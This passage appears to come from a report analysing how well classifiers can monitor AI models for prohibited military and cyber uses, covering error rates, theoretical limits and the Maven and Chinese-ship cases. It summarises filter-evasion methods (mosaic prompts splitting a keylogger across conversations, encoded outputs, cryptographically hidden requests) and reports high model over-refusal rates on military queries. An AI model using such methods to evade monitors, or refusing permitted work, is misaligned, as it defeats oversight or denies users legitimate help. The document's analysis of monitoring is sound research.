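Tests on chemistry questions give a first indication of how far the false positive rate would rise. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 ordinary chemistry queries from the WildChat collection. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, which consists of very hard questions written by specialists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

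For military work, the most direct evidence is about refusals by the models themselves. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic queries written by US Army veterans. The queries were ones that soldiers commonly have and that a model might treat as unsafe. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of them, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at two-thirds.

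These figures are far too high to use as false positive rates for a military network, because the veterans picked queries they expected models to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so benefits if ordinary ones look unusable, although one of the company's own models refused 96.7%. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, recorded far fewer refusals. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1% of its questions and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7%. However, refusals tended to be concentrated among questions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as questions about when the rules of engagement allow an attack or how to treat detainees.

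Most of these refusals come from a model's training rather than from a separate classifier. The closest available measure of a classifier's behavior is the share of blank replies, which FitzGerald and colleagues tentatively attribute to safeguards running outside the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blanks for 12.8% of the veterans' queries. If a tenth of an army's permitted traffic looked like those queries, and a classifier flagged 12.8% of that tenth and 0.05% of the rest, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.3%, and precision in the military example would be about 41%. The 5% assumed in the table is therefore pessimistic but not absurd. A real estimate would need a random sample of military traffic, which none of these studies had.

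FitzGerald and colleagues first tried to automate their scoring by asking a language model whether each reply was a refusal. The model often labelled complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent subject matter had triggered its own safety training. They fixed this by first searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and calling the model only when one appeared. A developer that uses a language model to review flagged military exchanges could encounter the same error.

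Cybersecurity poses a similar difficulty because defenders and attackers use the same techniques. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle groups includes penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its systems to find weak points. Anthropic says this work differs from crime only in who is doing it and with whose authorisation. For now, it aims to block the whole group. A blocked penetration test is a false positive if the developer's rule forbids only crime, but a correct block if the rule forbids helping anyone hack.

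Even routine programming can set off these classifiers. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a 9 July update to OpenAI's coding tool Codex that classified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. SC Media, citing The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude's coding tool flagging apparently harmless work. Complaints can't give an error rate, because nobody counts the users who had no trouble, but they show where the errors cluster. Anthropic warns users of Sonnet 4.5, the model in the December test, that its filters react to encoded text and to the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. A classifier with a low average error rate can therefore still have a high error rate for a particular programmer or biologist.

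Approving customers in advance helps but doesn't remove all the errors. Anthropic offers less restrictive classifiers to verified security professionals, but still tells them to expect some blocks on work it allows.

### What moving the threshold trades

A developer can catch more violations by lowering the score at which the classifier flags an exchange, but it will also flag more permitted ones. The rate of exchange depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of permitted and prohibited exchanges each follow a bell curve of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the 90% and 0.05% of the public service above. Moving the threshold then has these effects on a day's ten million exchanges:

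| Share of violations caught | False positive rate | Correct flags, of 10 violations | False flags | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00024% | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 9 | 5,000 | 11 |
| 99% | 1.2% | 9.9 | 124,000 | 258 |
| 99.9% | 6.9% | 9.99 | 692,000 | 1,442 |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% catches about one more violation a day and adds 119,000 false flags. The last few violations add the most false flags because they look most like permitted work. These figures assume that scores follow neat bell curves, which real scores don't, so only the general pattern carries over.

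Anthropic has set this trade-off at very different points. The prototype it gave to paid attackers for the first Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A later version refused 1.74% and did better against a sample of the same attacks. Anthropic had moved the threshold and also improved the classifier, partly by training it on many more examples of harmless content. Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

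Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many exchanges.

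Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology query to Fable 5. In August 2026 it reported that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser boundary.

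Secrecy also affects the trade-off between false positives and protection. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against some work on developing AI models, and Anthropic made the safeguards visible after users objected. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while the company can target hidden ones more narrowly, with "very few false positives". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers against new threats. A developer that tells customers when it has blocked them may have to block more harmless work to get the same protection.

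### Reliable as a filter, as an alarm and as proof

Whether an error rate is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flags. A filter blocks exchanges automatically, so the false positive rate matters most to honest users. At 0.05%, someone who sends 20 permitted requests a day will have one blocked about every 100 days. At 5%, they will have about one blocked every day, and people will look for another tool. Precision matters less for a filter. Blocking 5,000 harmless chemistry questions to stop nine requests for help with nerve agents may be worthwhile, particularly if users can rephrase or get an answer from a weaker model.

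A person has to review each alarm, so precision must be high enough to keep that person paying attention. On the public service, each reviewer would read 480 flagged exchanges a day and find, on average, fewer than one real violation. If tired reviewers recognised only 80% of the violations they saw, the monitor as a whole would catch 72% of violations instead of 90%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes the dilemma for security teams, which is that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

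A developer can reduce this problem by counting flags per account. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, a customer with 1,000 permitted exchanges a month should get about one false flag every two months, so ten in a month would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This works only if false flags are spread evenly across accounts. They may not be, since a programmer whose every request contains a version identifier that triggers false flags might get ten in a morning.

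OpenAI's promise to "independently verify" its red lines requires proof of compliance, which is the most demanding use of a classifier and depends mostly on the miss rate. Axelsson's calculation shows that when violations are rare, the share of unflagged exchanges that are permitted is close to 100% no matter how poor the detector is, so it is weak evidence of compliance. On the public service, that share would be 99.9999% even if the classifier never flagged anything.

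How much an auditor can learn from finding no violations depends on the classifier's miss rate, the share of violations it fails to flag. Suppose the auditor thinks a customer is equally likely to have broken the rule once or not at all, and reviewers check every flag correctly and confirm no violations. If the miss rate is 10%, the auditor should lower the probability of a breach from 50% to 9%. If it is 90%, the probability falls only to 47%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the customer complied. An auditor who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell how far to lower the probability.

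A large surveillance programme may be little easier for a classifier to catch than a single breach. If a classifier catches 90% of violations and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one violation in a thousand. But the programme's thousand exchanges could all use the same prompt with a different person's records pasted in, and a classifier that misreads one will probably misread the others too.

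The developer could estimate the miss rate by planting test violations. If it planted 300 and the classifier flagged them all, the developer could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below about 1%. That result would hold only for violations that resemble the planted ones.

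## What can no classifier learn from the text alone?

A developer can lower a classifier's error rates with better training data or a larger model, but only to a limit, because the score depends only on the input. If a permitted use and a prohibited use produce identical text, the classifier gives both the same score, so any threshold either blocks both or lets both through.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 identical requests in a day, each with the same drone image and the same instruction to rank the vehicles by threat. In 980 cases, an officer reads the ranking and decides whether to fire. The other 20 requests come from a system that fires at the top-ranked vehicle without anyone's approval. A classifier that sees only the request can't tell the two groups apart. If the developer blocks the request, it stops 980 permitted uses, and if it allows the request, it misses all 20 violations.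 Blocking half of the requests at random would stop about 490 permitted uses and miss about 10 violations.

A better model would not change these numbers. At best, it could correctly estimate that such a request has a 2% chance of coming from the prohibited system, and the developer would still have to choose one answer for all 1,000 requests.

### The lowest possible error

Call the text x, and let η(x) (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that text x belongs to a prohibited use. For the ranking request, η(x) is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A classifier that allows x is wrong with probability η(x), and one that blocks x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). The best it can do is to choose the smaller of the two for every text, which gives a lower limit on its overall error:

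error ≥ E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, and E means the average over all traffic, with each text counted as often as it occurs. Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. As an illustration, suppose a military network carries 10,000 exchanges a day, in three forms:

| Request | Exchanges | From a prohibited use | η(x) | Better decision | Errors left |
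|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this vehicle manual | 8,900 | 0 | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| Rank these vehicles by threat | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | Allow | 20 |
| The same, with a note that software will fire at the top entry | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | Block | 10 |

The ten permitted requests in the last row come from a simulation. The best possible classifier makes 30 errors in 10,000 requests, an error rate of 0.3%, but it misses 20 of the 110 violations, or 18%. Even allowing every request would give an error rate of only 1.1%.

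The formula also counts all errors as equally bad, and the developer cannot learn from the text how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongly blocked request. If it is c times as bad, the developer should block a text whenever η(x) is greater than 1/(1 + c). For the ranking request, that happens once c exceeds 49. A developer who thinks an unapproved strike is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing an officer should therefore block all 1,000 requests, even though this takes a permitted tool away from the army.

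η(x) also depends on who is sending the text. On a public chatbot, where the people ranking military vehicles are mostly hobbyists, it might be close to zero, while on a network that connects to weapons it could be much higher. A developer who trains a classifier on one customer's traffic and runs it on another's may get the wrong probability for the same words.

### How much the two kinds of traffic overlap

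A second formula limits how low the false positive rate and the miss rate can be together. Let P₁ be the distribution of texts from prohibited uses, meaning how often each text occurs, and let P₀ be the same for permitted uses. For any collection of texts, the share of prohibited traffic that falls in it may differ from the share of permitted traffic that does. The largest such difference over all collections is the total variation distance, TV. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no text occurs in both.

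A classifier picks out one such collection, the texts it flags. Call it A. The classifier catches a share P₁(A) of violations and wrongly flags a share P₀(A) of permitted exchanges, so:

false positive rate + miss rate = P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A) ≥ 1 − TV

The inequality holds because TV is the largest possible gap between the two probabilities, so P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed it. For the 1,000 identical requests alone, TV is 0, so the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to at least 1. To catch 90% of the violations among them, a classifier would have to block at least 90% of the permitted requests.

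On the network in the table, TV is about 0.90. The two kinds of ranking request together produce this gap, because they contain all the prohibited exchanges and 10% of the permitted ones. No classifier can therefore get the sum of its two error rates below 10%. Blocking every ranking request reaches that limit, with no misses and a false positive rate of 10%. Blocking only the requests with the note lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% but misses 18% of the prohibited exchanges.

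Under this formula, catching 90% of violations while flagging only 0.05% of permitted exchanges requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.8995 between prohibited and permitted traffic. Anyone who claims such rates for a red line needs evidence that the two differ that much.

### One answer for everyone who sends a message

*Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, uses a similar thought experiment. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access models, and is separate from the lists of permitted and prohibited content that Anthropic uses to train its classifiers.

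Anthropic advises Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending it the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making such gases. Since Claude can't tell the senders apart, Anthropic describes Claude's responses as "more like *policies* than individual choices".

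Anthropic thinks some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It thinks Claude should help with other tasks even if most of the people asking want to do harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. If one user in 1,000 would do harm, refusing all of them makes sense when that harm is more than 999 times as bad as refusing one honest user.

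This is a sensible way to choose which errors to make, but it doesn't reduce their number. Anthropic also writes that a user who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a red line is supposed to prevent the prohibited use, and an unapproved strike still crosses the line if the deployer lied to get it.

Anthropic adds that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, because the company and its customers can have independent safeguards. A classifier that reads the same exchange is not independent in the relevant sense, because it relies on the same text. If a system runs trained refusals, a probe and a second classifier in sequence, its final decision still depends only on that text, so both formulas apply to the system as a whole.

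### Phishing emails are ordinary emails

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known general version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They use the example of phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell the recipient only that a project deadline is close and that they need to open a file. Only the file is malicious, and the model never receives it. A model can therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails of that kind, including the ones that marketing departments want.

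Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model without this context will both let misuse through and refuse innocent requests. They were writing mainly about the model's own safety training, but the phishing example applies equally to a classifier that reads the prompt and the draft email.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included intimate images made without a person's consent, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. A developer can still refuse all intimate images, and they think this tradeoff is worthwhile. As with emails, identical content can be harmful in one case and harmless in another, but a blanket refusal of intimate images deprives the public of much less.

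Their argument is weaker for biological weapons. They write that most of a would-be attacker's questions concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help. That follows only if the developer insists on a miss rate of zero. Anthropic has moved away from its near-total block on biology queries to Claude Fable 5, which suggests that harmful and legitimate queries overlap only partly, although the company has published no miss rate that would confirm this.

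Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or deployment setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted exceptions, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. The phishing argument is strong when a red line is defined by the context of use, but weak when it is defined by the content itself.

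### Theorems about filters

Computer scientists have also tried to prove limits on what filters can do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) offers three arguments about filters that judge text by its meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues' first argument uses Rice's theorem. If some programs' behaviour has a property, such as deleting the user's files, and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. A filter that must judge whether code is harmful therefore can't always be right. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs, which would still be useful.

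In the second argument, a user can tell the model to encode its answer in any reversible way, and the filter sees only the answer. Any harmless-looking sentence might then be a harmful one in code. If the filter has to block harmful content in every code the user might know, it must block either everything or nothing. This holds only if the model can apply whatever code the user describes and the filter doesn't read the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues note that the result fails for filters that read both the prompt and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

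In the third argument, which they call a mosaic prompt, the user collects harmless pieces and assembles them. For instance, a user could ask for three things in separate conversations:

- an email from a company asking the recipient to download an attachment
- a function that saves keystrokes to a file
- a function that emails a file's contents to a remote server

A user can combine separate answers into a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a victim types, and a message that tricks the victim into installing it. In the extreme case, the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no", and the user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations.

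Mosaic prompts also have limits, because the user must already know how the pieces fit together, and the extreme version works only if the filter lets through strange requests for single bits. But of the three arguments, this one comes closest to ordinary use, because a task can be split across exchanges without anyone trying to fool a filter. An agency that compiles files on a whole city might have its software send one unremarkable request per resident, and a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would never receive the whole collection. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with context-dependent definitions of harm, user monitoring, and access controls that limit who can reach which data and tools.

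Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, based on cryptography. They show that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The construction works like this:

1. A language model writes by drawing each word at random from a list of likely words, and a string of random bits decides the draws.
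2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request. The result looks like random bits, so the attacker uses it in place of random bits to generate an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The model receiving the prompt works backwards from the words to the bits, solves a puzzle to find the decryption key, and carries out the hidden request.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the key the prompt looks like any other.

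The puzzle is to square a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n, which gives r^(2^t) mod n. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, ten squarings give 16. An attacker who built n by multiplying the primes 7 and 11 can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the attacker only needs to compute 2⁴, which is also 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without the primes. The attacker can therefore make the puzzle quickly and set t so high that the model can solve it but the filter can't.

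The proof requires a model that decodes and obeys such messages, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that used a seemingly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million. They have shown that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. The theorem also covers only filters that read prompts and can't see inside the model. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, and the company's exchange classifier would receive the harmful answer in plain words.

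A further theorem extends the result to outputs. A malicious model can hide harm in its answers so well that even a filter with more computing power than the model can't find it. The theorem assumes that an "oracle", standing for whatever happens in the world, determines how harmful an answer is, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues conclude from such results that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That is fair as a statement about guarantees, but it doesn't mean filters catch little in practice, since the proofs depend on adversaries who hide messages on purpose.

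These cryptographic limits differ from the identical-text argument. In the constructions of Ball and colleagues, the secret is in the text and a filter with unlimited time would find it, whereas the text of the 1,000 ranking requests does not contain the deciding fact. The identical-text argument does not depend on cryptography, a rigged model or a clever attacker, so it applies directly to ordinary use whenever permitted and prohibited requests overlap.

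### Clues, questions and inspections

Real traffic is rarely as uniform as 1,000 identical requests, and even small differences between requests can help a lot. Suppose that 19 of the 20 automatic requests ask for the ranking in a format that other software can read, and that 98 of the officers' 980 requests do the same because their tool shows the results on a map. If the developer blocks all requests for this format, it catches 19 violations and wrongly blocks 98 requests instead of 980. Only about one in six blocked requests is prohibited, but this is far better than blocking everything. This works only until the builders of the automatic system change the format.

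Another option is to redraw the line so that a classifier can apply it from the text alone. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests for help with hacking by their technical substance instead of the user's stated intent. They score a request on five things: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky the attack is, how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The last score plays much the same role as 1 − η(x).

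A content-based rule gives consistent decisions without guessing at anyone's motives. It works best where much of the danger is in the request itself, as with a working exploit. But the technical work of ranking vehicles is the same whether or not an officer reads the result, so the rule would have to permit both uses or forbid both.

A model can also ask the customer what the ranking is for. This helps when an honest customer has misunderstood the rules, because the answer adds a missing fact to the text. But a customer who means to break the rules can give the same answer an honest one would.

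An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools, may be able to check some of what a user tells it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) points out that models tend to refuse to hack a website because they recognise its address, without examining the target. It proposes that an agent first inspect the site's headers, security certificates and content, then base its decision on both what it has verified and what the user says. This can expose some lies about the target, but it can't show that the owner of a real website has agreed to a test. An agent inside a deployer's system can also inspect only what the deployer lets it reach.

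### Context from the party being watched

The most general reply is mathematical. Suppose the classifier receives some extra fact z along with the text x, such as who the customer is or what happened to the last answer. The lowest possible error can then fall or stay the same, but it can't rise:

E[min(η(x, z), 1 − η(x, z))] ≤ E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

This is because a classifier that receives z can always ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a practical version of this point, arguing that investigating an account is easier than judging a single query. An account may have made hundreds of queries, and analysts can sometimes connect them to an attack that has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign on social media.

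Suppose that each of the 1,000 identical requests in the earlier example can carry a record from the console where an officer approves strikes. Of the 980 permitted requests, 970 carry the record and 10 lack it because of a fault. None of the 20 automatic requests carries one. If the developer blocks the 30 requests without a record, it stops every violation and wrongly blocks only 10 permitted requests. The lowest possible number of errors falls from 20 to 10.

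Now suppose the record is only a line of text, "an officer will review this ranking", which the deployer's own software adds to the prompt. The team that built the automatic system adds the same line to its prompts. If the classifier still relies on the line, it allows all 20 violations and still blocks the 10 officers with the faulty console. That is 30 errors, compared with 20 if it had allowed everything without any extra context.

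This doesn't contradict the inequality, which is about the best possible use of z. The best classifier would ignore the line once it became worthless, but a real classifier, trained when the line was reliable, would keep using it. The developer can't detect the change by reading more of the same traffic, because a false line looks exactly like a true one. The record helps only if it comes from someone other than the team whose system it clears, such as an inspector who has watched the approval console in use.

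## Can a classifier tell that a model is part of an autonomous weapon?

The US military has written rules about who must select a target, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon refers to them. A classifier enforcing the ban on autonomous weapons must apply those rules to the text that passes through the model, but that text often doesn't show who selects the target.

### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

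The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system that meets this definition counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, ranking the ones selected, timing the shot and steering the missile. The operator may select a single object or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a class, such as "any tank of this model". Someone who sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore using an autonomous weapon,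 even though a person chose the valley and the kind of target.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether a person selected the target. A language model can therefore do most of the targeting work in a semi-autonomous weapon, or very little in an autonomous one.

The directive doesn't ban either kind, but it requires the military to design both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 one, and the Arms Control Association also noted that it left the phrase unexplained. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said the phrase had been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been significant.

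The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement, but it doesn't require an officer to approve each strike. A classifier that looked for such approval would enforce a stricter rule than the directive.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. A supervised system that defends a base or a ship by shooting down incoming missiles doesn't need this approval, and in urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber operations, systems that aren't weapon systems, or unarmed drones, including those that film a target for someone else to hit. It might not apply to a language model that ranks targets on a distant server either, depending on where one thinks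 the weapon system ends.

### What the contract forbids

The contract clause that OpenAI published is narrower than its red line against directing autonomous weapons. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". To decide whether an exchange breaches this clause, a classifier would need to know:

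1. whether the model's output reaches a weapon, or software that commands one
2. whether that weapon is autonomous, which depends on who selects its targets
3. whether the model directs it "independently", or a person can change or reject what the model proposes
4. whether some law, regulation or policy requires human control of that weapon in that situation

An exchange might reveal the first three, for instance if the prompt describes the whole operation. It would rarely reveal the fourth, which depends on whether the weapon passed its senior review, whether an exception or waiver covers it, and on the operation's rules of engagement.

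The fourth is also ambiguous. The directive requires room for human judgment but doesn't state a general rule that people must control autonomous weapons. On one reading, once senior officials have approved such a weapon, no policy requires human control of it and the contract lets a model direct it. On the other, "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a kind of human control, so the clause always applies. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which reading it intends. On the first reading, a use could comply with the contract and still cross OpenAI's own red line, which has no such exception. OpenAI would have to choose between enforcing the contract and enforcing the red line before it could label training examples.

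The classifier's designers would also have to decide which year's policies count. OpenAI says it is those in force at the time of the agreement, but in the published wording, the clause gives no date for "Department policy". Only the sentence about testing weapons gives a date for the directive, 25 January 2023.

The Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons are changing. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the department should update its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets in April. The new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a person initiates them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*,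 a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A system that a person only monitors is autonomous by the directive's definition if the AI selects a target and initiates the attack, because the person has not selected the target.

The doctrine describes a possible future. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. But the department is reorganising for more autonomy. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

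### One target, from camera to missile

Militaries describe an attack as a chain of steps. The table gives an example of what a deployer could ask a language model to do at each step, using the case of a truck that might be a rocket launcher.

| Step | Request to the model | What the monitor receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Choose which road a drone should film next | The map and the chosen road | Whether the drone is armed |
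| Detection | List the vehicles in a video frame | The frame and the list | Who or what will read the list |
| Identification | Judge from images and intercepted messages whether the truck is a launcher | The evidence supplied and the answer | Evidence held in other databases |
| Ranking | Order forty vehicles by threat and suggest a weapon for each | The vehicles and the ranking | Whether an officer or a program takes the top entry |
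| Approval | Summarise the case for the officer who decides | The summary | Who the officer is, how long they have, and whether they can refuse |
| Firing | Turn the decision into an order for the launch system | The order and its coordinates | Whether the approval was real, and whether the order goes to a weapon or a simulator |

Software is allowed to do everything in the first four rows as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. A classifier that recognised targeting perfectly would flag all of it, and on a network where targeting is permitted, nearly every flag would be a false positive. The ranking step is the one where permitted and prohibited requests can be word for word the same.

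At the approval step, the classifier lacks information about the person approving the targets. The deployer's log might show that software sent out forty recommendations at 14:02:00 and that forty approvals came back four seconds later, too quickly for anyone to have studied the targets. A single approval in four seconds is harder to interpret, because the officer may have been watching the target on another screen for an hour. A ten-minute delay may only mean that the officer was busy with something else.

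Even a slow approval can be a formality. It matters whether the officer has any evidence besides the model's summary, whether they can refuse without trouble from a superior, and how often they do refuse. If an officer has accepted the last 1,000 recommendations, either the model is extremely good or the officer isn't checking. The exchange that produces the next recommendation doesn't include any of this history.

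The text doesn't show that a weapon is involved until the firing step. Even then, the order may be identical whether or not an officer has just approved it, so a classifier can't tell from the text who selected the target.

### Claude in the Maven system

The best-known case of a language model in this chain is Claude's use in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. US forces used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), the opening air attack relied on Anthropic's tools hours after the president announced that the government would stop using them.

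The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also recommended weapons, taking stock levels into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The reports don't separate Claude's work from that of Maven's other software, but these tasks belong mostly to the identification and ranking steps.

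*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes an older military aim of sorting 1,000 objects into friend and foe within an hour, which would give a single person 3.6 seconds for each.

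A thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, is a good reason to ask whether approval had become a formality, but the pace alone can't show that it had. Many officers can work at once. If each target got ten minutes of one officer's attention, the reviews would take 167 hours in total, which about 21 officers could cover in eight-hour shifts. Planners may also have studied some of the targets weeks before.

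David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which the person who decides on a strike feels detached from its consequences because a machine did the thinking. Human judgement would then have failed even though a human was in the loop, and the model's exchanges would contain no sign of it.

If the Pentagon's account is right and people selected the targets, Maven was at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which Anthropic and OpenAI both allow. No public evidence contradicts that account, but a monitor that read only Claude's exchanges could not check it, because the approvals took place in other software or in conversations between officers.

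One strike early in the war hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and its systems didn't share information. If the note never reached the targeting system, no classifier could have found it in that system's text. Both companies' red lines also allow a strike that an officer approves, even if the decision is wrong, because they concern who makes it.

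### The Chinese ship

Another case from the same war involved no weapon software. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Neither the command nor the Pentagon has officially commented.

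Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced the finding, and called off the operation. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

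A person had to approve each step here, and people did eventually stop the operation. But the commanders who started it didn't know they were acting on a chatbot's guess, because the document they had looked like any other. They could have refused to approve the operation, and would have hesitated if they had known.

A use-policy classifier would have had nothing to flag, because it would have received only a question about a cargo list and then a request to format a report, both ordinary work for an intelligence analyst. Neither request mentioned a boarding, which other people began planning later. The model was connected to armed force through a report that people passed along, so even a complete list of the software connected to the chatbot would not have revealed the link. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, so its developer may not have been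 monitoring it.

### Does a model in the cloud stay out of the weapon?

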